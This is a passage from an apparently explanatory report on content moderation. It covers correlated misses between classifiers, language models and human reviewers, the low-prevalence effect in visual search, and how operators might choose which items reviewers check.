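An operator could also try to cover a classifier's misses with another model, which costs much less than human review, but this would have added little in Tan and colleagues' study. If the four models had failed independently, about 10% of the fakes would have gotten past all four, but 39% did.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a better second model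 may be less useful as a check than its accuracy suggests.

Differences in design don't necessarily prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer, with language models that explain their verdicts. The tasks included grading essays and chatbot replies. The language models repeated 96% of one model's confident wrong verdicts and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half.

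That study treated human labels as the correct answers, so some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers to mislabeled items. Even so, the text results are consistent with those from the photographs, where errors overlapped much less between people and models than between two models.

Adding more people has limits too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who made cancer diagnoses without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Simulated majority votes among the same people were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the votes would have reached 75.6%, so they achieved about a third of that gain.

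### How human labels can hide shared misses

All of these comparisons depend on knowing the correct answers. In content moderation, human annotators usually supply them, and as with the Bluesky studies, an audit that relies on their labels can't count the harmful items that people miss. It also counts a reviewer's failure to notice such an item as a correct decision.

The earlier example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful pictures, 800 plain and 200 crowded. In 80 of the crowded ones, the figure is so well hidden that nobody notices it in ordinary review. People find the figure in the other 120 and miss 5% of the plain pictures through random slips. The classifier misses half of the crowded pictures, whether or not people can see the figure.

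| | True figures | Figures from an audit with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures | 1,000 | 880 |
| Classifier's misses | 140 | 98 |
| Shared misses | 42 | 2 |
| Conditional miss rate | 30% | 2% |

In the audit, people would appear to catch almost everything the classifier misses. The audit would also count the classifier's 40 correct reports of hidden figures as false alarms, penalising it where it outperforms people. Adding more annotators would remove the random slips but would not reveal the hidden figures.

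Jiang and colleagues' study avoids part of this problem, because biopsies confirmed every cancer. But the experts, who knew about the later diagnosis, counted a cancer as missed only if they could see it on the earlier mammogram. That is a fair way to judge radiologists, but it excludes the cancers that no person could have seen.

Labels from a model also hide the errors it shares with the models being tested. Kim and colleagues scored each model's answers against those of another model, the judge, instead of the true answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared errors counted as correct. Knight and Leveson made a similar criticism of earlier software experiments, in which researchers had assumed that two programs were right whenever they agreed.

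The surest way to avoid the trap is to know the correct label before anyone looks at the item. Tan and colleagues knew which photographs were fake because they had made the fakes themselves. An operator can do something similar for context shift by taking a picture that everyone recognises as harmful in plain surroundings and changing only the surroundings. The label still applies even if nobody notices the harmful part in the new scene. The operator only has to check that the change didn't cover or alter that part.

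Annotators labeling pictures from real traffic need more time and information than reviewers get. They can work without a time limit, enlarge every part of the picture, and read the caption and the uploader's other posts. Shared misses occur only among pictures that both the classifier and the reviewers passed, so the operator should also give annotators a random sample of those pictures.

Even this search may miss some harmful items. Missing a nude figure that nobody can make out may do little harm, because viewers probably won't notice it either. But an image of real child abuse harms the child whether or not viewers recognise what it shows.

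### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies showed reviewers harmful items in changed surroundings at the rate they would see them at work. Half the photographs Tan and colleagues' participants saw were fake, and the participants knew some would be. Every case in Zöller and colleagues' study had a diagnosis to find, and all 729 women in Jiang and colleagues' study had cancer. Amoei and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has published the four-cell table for doctors and a model on cases from a hospital that uses the model. The 30% conditional miss rate in the example above is therefore only an illustration, and there is no measured figure for content moderation to replace it yet.

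An operator could measure this overlap by preparing each harmful item in both plain and crowded surroundings and showing each reviewer only one version, mixed with harmless pictures that are equally crowded. At a realistic rate of harm, such as one picture in 100, reviewers would have to judge 20,000 pictures to see 200 of the classifier's misses, or 500 pictures each for 40 reviewers. If half of the pictures were harmful, 400 would be enough, but people may search less carefully when harm is rare, so this smaller test could make reviewers look better than they are at work.

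## Allowing for the rarity of harmful items

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a review queue, prevalence is the share of items that are harmful, and it is especially low among items that a classifier has passed. Singh and colleagues, for example, found four misses by Bluesky's classifier among 1,000 random posts. Cancer is about as rare among women screened for breast cancer, at three or four in 1,000, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

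### Experiments with rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

Two years later, Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of bags. Misses rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. This was mainly because people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon, according to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021).

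Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare items. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners found a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

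Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of banned item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They found only 27% of the 30 rarest kinds, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, falling by about the same number of percentage points each time the frequency halved. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* gives an adjusted R² of 0.92 for this relationship.

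Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. Content reviewers have the same problem, because a queue can contain a fair amount of harm overall but very little of any one kind, just as each particular sign of cancer is much rarer than cancer itself.

### Why people miss rare targets

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, so they reject more of the targets they look at. They also stop searching sooner, so they never look at some targets. Eye tracking can separate these two kinds of miss by showing whether a person's gaze landed on the target.

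Peltier and Becker tracked people's eyes as they searched displays, 10% of which contained a target. In 76% of misses, people had never looked at the target, and in the rest they had looked at it and rejected it, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) note in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*.

Stopping early matters most in crowded pictures. A reviewer who stops after checking ten people will have checked everyone in a picture of eight, but only a quarter of a crowd of 40.

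The two kinds of miss may need different remedies. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people who practised searching X-rayed bags became much better at recognising targets they looked at, but no more likely to look at them. Showing reviewers more examples of nudity might likewise help them judge a doubtful figure without helping them find it. Donnelly and colleagues also found that both kinds of miss became more common as the objects in a display overlapped more.

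Wolfe and his colleagues found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). In a later experiment, 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). Haste from repeating the same answer therefore can't explain the whole effect of prevalence. The result also suggests that people who review mostly harmful items, as in some flagged streams, may become too ready to report harm.

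#### Pressing the wrong key

Some misses happen after a person has seen the target. Someone who has answered "no" to dozens of displays in a row may press the same key again out of habit. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to search for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Misses without a correction key | Misses after corrections |
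|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they must have realised they had seen a tool. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity had mostly caused errors of action, since the remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant. But only ten people had the key, and each saw 20 tools at the lowest prevalence, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real rise. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

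People in this experiment took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff expect such slips to matter less in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they cite a study in which prevalence had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. A moderator who decides in a few seconds works more like the people in the experiment. A button that reopens the previous item would be a simple precaution against such slips.

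The published figures also show that the criterion is a poor guide to why people miss targets. Without the correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% at 50% prevalence to 0.06% at 2%. By the formulas in the first section, d′ was about 3.7 in both cases, while c rose from 0.6 to 1.4. These estimates are rough because people raised only a handful of false alarms. Many of the misses apparently came from pressing the wrong key, even though the estimates look like the result of a stricter criterion alone. A higher c means that people reported fewer targets, whether they doubted what they saw, stopped early or pressed the wrong key.

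#### Thinking about something else

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose that people also miss rare targets because their minds wander. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds wandered more when only 10% of displays contained a target than when half did.

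Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets added little to their predictions of who would miss one. They still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well. The experiment also relied on people to report their own mind wandering, and tiredness could cause both mind wandering and misses.

When people's minds wandered, they took slightly longer to answer correctly that a target was absent. An operator that records decision times, as suggested in the section on search, therefore shouldn't take a slow decision as proof of a careful search.

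#### Rare kinds of harm in a busy queue

Becker and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on being able to stop a search early. Some people watched letters drift across the screen and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. They never had to answer "absent", so they had no search to cut short. Others searched still displays that stayed on screen for six seconds. Across both groups, people found 48% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of the displays or six-second periods, and 44% when they appeared in 10%. The drop was about the same for moving and still letters.

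In a second experiment, one target letter appeared in 40% of the displays or periods and the other in 10%, so half contained a target. People found 41% of the common targets and 37% of the rare ones. The difference is small, but 10% is not very rare. Becker and colleagues suggest that people pass over objects unless they look enough like the target to attract attention, and that rarity makes this first selection stricter.

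Operators can't rely on common harms to keep reviewers alert to rare ones. A reviewer who often finds nudity may still overlook signs of self-harm if those signs seldom appear. Operators should therefore measure misses separately for each kind of harm.

### What the studies show together

The experiments differ in task and prevalence, so a combined estimate is useful. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications.

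They found a large shift towards a stricter criterion when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because they subtracted the criterion at low prevalence from the criterion at medium prevalence. Hedges' g measures a difference relative to the variation in people's results, so 1.80 doesn't mean people moved their criterion by 1.80 standard deviations of evidence.

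Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). On average, people could tell targets from other items about equally well at either prevalence, but they were less likely to report a target when targets were rare. Novices and professionals did not differ reliably either, which agrees with the results from newly trained screeners.

The criterion shift was 0.97 larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, though the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Summary feedback after a block of displays had no reliable effect, but all the estimates for it came from a single publication.

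The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation, and they expect future studies to find a stricter criterion too, with g anywhere from −3.50 to −0.10. However, they excluded more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications gave too little data. The average of −1.80 could therefore overstate the shift, especially for workplaces where people get no immediate feedback.

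The effect of very rare harm is also uncertain, because most of the studies used a prevalence between 2% and 5%. Across the studies, g grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. If that linear trend continued, a fall from 5% to 0.5% would add only about 0.24 to the shift. The logarithmic pattern in Airport Scanner suggests a much larger loss, since harm would be ten times rarer. The second prediction is more worrying for content that a classifier has passed, and an operator can't choose between the two on the laboratory evidence alone.

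### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also make people more willing to report a target. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots less common for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the beginning.

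The change persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent. It also occurred with threatening faces. In the last of the seven studies, people acted as members of an ethics committee and judged 240 written research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Judging proposals is more like applying a content policy than searching for a letter is.

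Levari and colleagues never told people whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues therefore repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback, lowering the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The same people became stricter about what they called blue when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more lenient when they didn't. Their sensitivity hardly changed. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave a similar result.

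Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep something constant, and that feedback changes what they can track. Without feedback, they know only their own answers, so they may notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can also track their errors. A reviewer who misses 16% of harmful items and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless ones will make eight errors of each kind in 100 items if half are harmful. If only ten are harmful, the same reviewer will make about two misses and 14 false alarms. A reviewer who wants to balance the two will start to report fewer items as harmful.

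### Which change to expect in reviewers

Reviewers seldom learn the truth about each item. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of how security professionals check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a screener if someone already knew the right answer. Results without feedback depend on the task, so reviewers might widen their definition of harm, but they might instead miss more of it.

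Several experiments have compared the two conditions in more realistic tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), Wolfe asked online volunteers to judge pictures of skin lesions. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), whose results Caruso and colleagues summarise, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked novices and experts to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Cox tested 106 people with feedback and 98 without in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026), using a letter search with targets in 80% or 20% of the displays. The table compares these experiments with the earlier ones.

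| Experiment | Task | Effect of rarity with feedback | Effect of rarity without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Classify dots or shapes | Stricter criterion | More lenient criterion |
| *How one block of trials influences the next* | Classify skin lesions | Stricter criterion | No reliable change |
| *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* | Classify blood cells | Stricter criterion | No reliable change |
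| Cox | Search for a letter | More misses | No reliable change in misses; more false alarms |
| Becker and colleagues | Search for a letter | Not tested | More misses |
| Dewis and colleagues | Search for a letter | Not tested | More misses |
| Fleck and Mitroff | Search for a tool | Not tested | More misses |

Without feedback, rarity increased misses in three of the four search experiments, but it did not make people stricter in any of the classification experiments. Cox's result may differ from the other searches because a target rate of 20% is not very rare. Fleck and Mitroff told people before each set how common the targets would be. Reviewers who know from experience or from a manager that a queue contains few harmful items may likewise search it less thoroughly, even without feedback.

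The effect of rarity should therefore depend on the kind of content. A reviewer looking for a small nude figure in a crowd has to search, so we should expect more misses as such figures become rare, though perhaps fewer than in experiments with constant feedback. A reviewer deciding whether a suggestive pose or an insulting remark breaks the rules has to classify, and may gradually start reporting milder examples. This could correct some misses that come from a classifier's narrow definition of harm, but it would also produce more false alarms and would not help with a figure the reviewer never looks at.

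Reviewers may also get feedback that covers only one kind of error. If an operator tells them only about successful appeals against removals, they will hear about their false alarms but not their misses. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report targets. Feedback limited to false alarms would probably make reviewers less willing to flag items.

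A criterion can last after the conditions that produced it have changed. In the skin-lesion experiment, people who had judged rare lesions with feedback remained stricter in the next block. Similarly, in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with shapes, people who had the feedback condition first did not become more lenient afterwards. An operator that trains reviewers on a realistic mix of mostly harmless items, and corrects every answer, could therefore send them to work with a criterion already too strict.

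### Which pictures lose the most

A worked example shows what a stricter criterion does to different pictures. Measure a reviewer's cut-off in standard deviations above the average evidence for harmless pictures. The average for harmful pictures is then at d′, which gives:

miss rate = share of the standard bell curve below (cut-off − d′)

Suppose that d′ is 3.5 for plain pictures and 1.5 for crowded ones, and that the reviewer's cut-off starts at 1.25. For crowded pictures, 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25, and 40% of the bell curve is below that point. When harm becomes rare, the reviewer raises the cut-off by one standard deviation.

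| Cut-off | Plain harmful pictures missed | Crowded harmful pictures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1% | 40% | 11% |
| 2.25 | 11% | 77% | 1% |

A shift of one standard deviation is realistic. If sensitivity stayed the same in the 2005 experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% would correspond to a shift of 0.95 standard deviations.

The same shift adds about 9 percentage points to misses of plain pictures and 37 to misses of crowded ones. The evidence for most plain harmful pictures is strong enough to exceed either cut-off, but the evidence for many crowded ones lies between the two. Rarity therefore adds more misses when pictures are harder to judge, but only up to a point, because people miss most of the hardest pictures even without the shift. If d′ were only 0.5, misses would rise from 77% to 96%, an increase of 19 points.

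This matters when the classifier is also less accurate on crowded pictures. The classifier from the previous section misses 5% of plain harmful pictures and 50% of crowded ones. If a fifth of harmful pictures are crowded, and the reviewer's and classifier's errors are independent within each kind, raising the reviewer's cut-off increases their overall miss rate from 9% to 24% and their miss rate on pictures the classifier missed from 29% to 58%. A test with a high prevalence of harmful pictures could therefore suggest that reviewers catch about seven in ten of the classifier's misses, when at work they catch only about four in ten.

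The example may still be too optimistic, because it changes only the criterion. If reviewers also stopped searching sooner, their detection rate would fall more for crowded pictures than for plain ones.

### When a stricter criterion is reasonable

Raising the cut-off can be reasonable when harmful pictures are rare. Suppose a queue contains 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are harmful, with the same mix of plain and crowded ones. The higher cut-off causes about 15 more misses but prevents about 925 false alarms. If half the pictures were harmful, it would cause about 746 more misses and prevent only 467 false alarms.

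A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore require stronger evidence before flagging an item when harm is rare. This stricter cut-off is wrong for the operator only if a miss is more than about 62 times as bad as a false alarm (925 divided by 15). A miss may well be that bad for child abuse images, but perhaps not for mild nudity. An operator that measures reviewers by overall accuracy will reward the stricter cut-off in both cases. It should instead decide how many false alarms it will accept to prevent one miss of each kind of harm, and tell reviewers.

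### Correcting a test for rarity

The experiment proposed in the previous section needs 20,000 pictures if one in 100 is harmful, but only 400 if half are. Because rarity seems to change reviewers' criterion much more than their sensitivity, an operator may be able to run the smaller test and correct the result.

First, the operator uses the test to measure d′ separately for plain and crowded pictures. Then it has someone carefully recheck everything that reviewers report in their ordinary queue, which gives their false-alarm rate at work. Nearly all the items in that queue are harmless, so even a low rate can be measured well. If reviewers raised false alarms on 11% of harmless pictures in the test but only 1% at work, their cut-off has moved from about 1.25 to 2.25. If they also missed 40% of crowded harmful pictures in the test, the operator can predict that they miss about 77% at work.

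The same comparison shows which way rarity has moved the reviewers' criterion. A lower false-alarm rate at work suggests that they now need more evidence before calling an item harmful, and a higher one suggests that they have widened their definition of harm. The operator should compare rates on similar harmless items, because beach photographs will cause more false alarms than pictures of furniture.

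The correction assumes that sensitivity is the same in the test and at work. This may fail for reviewers who get bored or stop searching early, since they can miss a figure without ever weighing the evidence for it. The operator can check the prediction by placing a few known harmful items, called probe items, in the ordinary queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) also tested them as a remedy. If reviewers miss many more of the crowded probe items than the correction predicts, a stricter criterion does not explain all the misses.

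## Choosing which items people review

Because harm is rare, people can check only a small part of what a classifier passes, so the operator has to decide which part. It can send reviewers items the classifier flagged, a random sample of those it passed, passed items of a difficult kind, items the classifier was unsure about, or items that users report or appeal. This choice determines which misses reviewers can catch.

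An example shows how much the choices differ. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 items are harmful, and the classifier catches 900 of these but also flags 1% of the harmless items.

| | Flagged stream | Passed stream |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Share that is harmful | 8.3% | 0.01% |

### Flagged items

Reviewers who see only the flagged stream can save up to 9,990 harmless items from removal but can't recover any of the 100 misses.

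Reviewers can also release harmful items that the classifier caught. If they wrongly clear 10% of the 900 harmful items, the number that gets through rises by 90, from 100 to 190. The operator could require a second reviewer to agree before releasing anything, but this would nearly double the work, since most flagged items are false alarms and would need both reviews.

The benefit depends on how strict the classifier's cut-off is. Singh and colleagues judged a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed with 90% of the automated labels. Their sample contained equal numbers of each label, and weighting the labels by how often Bluesky used them in 2025 raises the figure to about 96%. Reviewers of a stream of labelled posts like Bluesky's would spend most of their time confirming correct labels.

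Reviewing only flagged items also limits what the classifier can learn. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that posts nobody reviews never receive a human label. If an operator retrains its classifier on reviewers' decisions, the training data will therefore include the classifier's false alarms but not the violations it missed.

### A random sample of passed items

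A random sample of 10,000 items that the classifier passed contains about one miss on average, and there is a 36% chance that it contains none. If reviewers catch 70% of the misses they see, they will find an average of 0.7 per sample. If they also wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, they will flag about 100 of them, so someone has to recheck everything they flag.

Finding no harm in a review is weak evidence that the classifier works well. Even if reviewers never overlooked anything, an operator that found no harm in 10,000 items could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 harmful items remained among those the classifier had passed.

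Random sampling gives every miss the same chance of selection, including kinds nobody has thought of. It also lets the operator estimate the total number of misses, provided the reviewers can recognise them.

Operators can make a sample more productive without losing this advantage entirely. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It gives each item a weight:

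weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

Items with more views or a higher risk score are more likely to enter the sample, and the constant gives even low-scoring items some chance. To correct for these uneven chances, the system gives more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. The resulting estimate of how often users see harmful content does not depend on the classifier's cut-off.

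This design is better for measuring harm than for finding harmful pictures that a classifier confidently rates as safe. A harmful picture with a very low risk score will rarely be sampled, and when it is, its weight will be so large that the estimate may jump.

Pinterest uses a multimodal language model to label most of the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and checks the model's labels against those of policy experts. Dobi and colleagues warn that when 0.1% of content is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported violations false. In the example, only 0.01% of the passed stream is harmful, so the same false-alarm rate would make a larger share false. A labelling model may also miss the same harmful items as the classifier, so people should check some of the items it labels harmless.

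### Passed items of a difficult kind

Suppose crowded scenes make up 5% of passed items, or about 49,500, but contain 60 of the 100 misses. A sample of 10,000 crowded scenes would then contain about 12 misses, compared with one in the random sample.

People may be worse at spotting harm in crowded scenes, but only a very large drop in accuracy would cancel this advantage. Reviewers who catch 70% of the misses in the random sample find 0.7 misses on average. To match that, they need to catch only about 6% of the 12 misses in the crowded sample. The break-even point is even lower for reviewers who struggle with crowds, because 60% of the misses in a random sample are also in crowded scenes, so they will find fewer misses in the random sample as well.

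The comparison is closer when measured in time. If a crowded picture takes 15 seconds and a plain one 5, as in the section on search, reviewing 10,000 crowded pictures takes 42 hours and reviewing 10,000 random ones takes 15. Reviewers have to catch about 16% of the harmful crowded pictures the classifier missed to find as many per hour as they would in a random sample. Even the reviewers in the previous section whose criterion had become stricter would exceed that rate, since they missed 77% of crowded harmful pictures and caught 23%.

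The operator needs evidence that the chosen kind of item is difficult. If random sampling has found only ten misses and six were in crowded scenes, the true share of misses in crowded scenes could be from 26% to 88%. At 26%, a sample of 10,000 crowded scenes would still contain about five misses, so the decision would be the same. But a targeted sample excludes the 40 misses in other scenes, and an operator that reviews only crowded scenes won't discover if the classifier develops a new blind spot elsewhere.

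Lykouris and Weng give a theoretical reason to review items that look safe on average. They argue that the value of a review depends on how much items of the same kind differ from one another, as well as on how harmful they are on average.

For example, suppose half the posts of one borderline kind each do 0.1 units of harm if kept, and wrongly removing any of the others also does 0.1. Keeping them all or removing them all does an average of 0.05 units of harm per post. In a second kind, one post in 100 does 50 units of harm if kept, and wrongly removing any of the rest does 1 unit. Automatically keeping them all does less harm than removing them all, but it still does an average of 0.5 units per post. A perfect review would therefore prevent ten times as much harm per post in the second kind, although the classifier would be right to call a typical post of that kind safe. A group of posts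 that occasionally includes an image of child abuse may resemble the second kind.

### Items the classifier is unsure about

Many platforms use two cut-offs. The program removes items that score above the upper one, passes those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. This works if the score separates the program's errors from its correct verdicts and people do better than the program on the items they receive.

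#### Evidence for handing over uncertain items

Both conditions held in a fact-checking experiment that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people and an AI system to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from AI-generated answers was accurate. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

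For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of human raters. People were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the AI system on 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI system alone and 80.6% for people alone.

The gain was small partly because the cut-off kept many errors from human review. The published percentages imply that the AI system made about 236 errors, of which only 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in sentences it judged with more confidence, so no person would have corrected them. Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

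An operator can also use past cases to learn when people do better than the classifier, instead of assuming that they do better whenever it is unsure. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) did this for medical scans in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Their program used the AI system's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true outcome for each past case to estimate, at each score, whether the clinicians or the AI system were more likely to be right. It then sent clinicians the new cases with scores at which they were more likely to be right.

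The researchers tested the method on mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Compared with the usual two readers and an arbitrator, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it improved results with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, they showed that no hand-over rule based on the score could have produced a significant gain.

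A content operator would find this method hard to copy because it needs true outcomes for cases the software passed. The screening programme had those outcomes because people read every mammogram and the researchers could see which women received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In the worked example, an operator would have to review about 500,000 randomly chosen items the software had passed to find 50 misses.

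#### When confidence is a poor guide

A more recent test on eight datasets found no average benefit. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, for tasks such as detecting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%.

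The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even the best routing rule for each combination scored 0.3 percentage points lower, on average, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that models found hard, so routing may work better elsewhere.

The confidence scores' main weakness was in ranking correct answers above wrong ones. When one correct and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 68%. An operator can rescale such scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But if the rescaling leaves the items in the same order, reviewers who check the 10% with the lowest confidence will still receive the same items.

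Shi and colleagues also tried routing by content, sending people the kinds of items on which earlier research had found that they outperform models. This caught more of the model errors that people could correct than routing by the model's consistency did, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers with human mistakes. For a safety classifier, that would mean more false alarms or harmful items released by reviewers. An operator that sends crowded scenes to reviewers therefore still needs someone to check what they report.

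A classifier's confidence can become even less useful after an update to the language model it relies on. Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Updating the language model may change the numbers it produces for the same text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by slightly altering the embeddings of online comments without retraining the classifier.

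A classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones 85% of the time, but a disturbance of about 2% reduced this to chance level. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. This happened because the classifier's confidence depends on how far a comment's score is from the cut-off. The disturbance pushed many comments to the wrong side without systematically moving them closer to the cut-off, where confidence is lower.

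The 72% counts false alarms as well as misses, and it comes from artificial disturbances that left the classifier almost useless, so it is not a reliable guide to the typical rate. Real updates may change embeddings in other ways. But the experiment shows that a classifier can fail badly without sending many more items to a queue for uncertain cases. Labelling a random sample after each update would reveal the problem.

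#### How many misses are near the cut-off

In Singh and colleagues' study, 22 of the 36 harmful images that Bluesky's rules had let through were near the cut-off. If the same share applied to the worked example, 61 of the 100 misses would be near the cut-off. If misses were split as in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, only 28 would be. If this uncertain range contains 2% of passed items, or about 20,000, a sample of 10,000 from it would contain 14 to 31 misses, more than the crowded sample would. But the other 39 to 72 misses would be outside the range, so people would not find them however many uncertain items they reviewed.

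An operator can check this before building such a queue by looking up the classifier's scores for misses it has already collected. It should leave out misses found by searching uncertain items, since those would make the uncertain range look more useful than it is. If most misses in crowded scenes have very low scores, the operator needs a separate queue for crowded scenes.

### User reports and appeals

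User reports can lead reviewers to harmful items that the classifier scored as safe. In the worked example, suppose users report 2,000 passed items and 20 of them are real misses. Reviewers would then find harm in 1% of reports, about 100 times the rate in the whole passed stream. These figures are only illustrative, since the number and accuracy of reports will differ between platforms.

Relying on user reports delays review, because someone has to see the harm before reporting it. On Bluesky, where moderators mostly see posts that users have reported, labels for threats came a median of 10.8 days after the post, and labels for intolerance came a median of 13 days after.

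User reports also depend on what viewers notice. Suppose 1,000 people see a harmful picture, and 1% of those who notice the harm report it. If half of the viewers notice, at least one report is almost certain. If only 1% notice, because the harmful detail is a small figure in a crowd, the chance of any report is about 10%. User reports can therefore have the same blind spot as the classifier and the reviewers.

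Some people notice harm but don't object to it. Dobi and colleagues point out that users may not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to how often users saw harmful content.

Users may also apply a different standard from the operator's. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed existing survey data in which 863 registered users of a US publisher's comment section judged real comments containing personal attacks, hate speech, threats or similar material. The users would have published about two-thirds of them. Their decisions were closer to those of the publisher's AI system than to those of its professional moderators, and the disagreements were greatest over hate speech. People are unlikely to report a comment they would publish, so reports may add least where users and the classifier are both more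 lenient than the policy.

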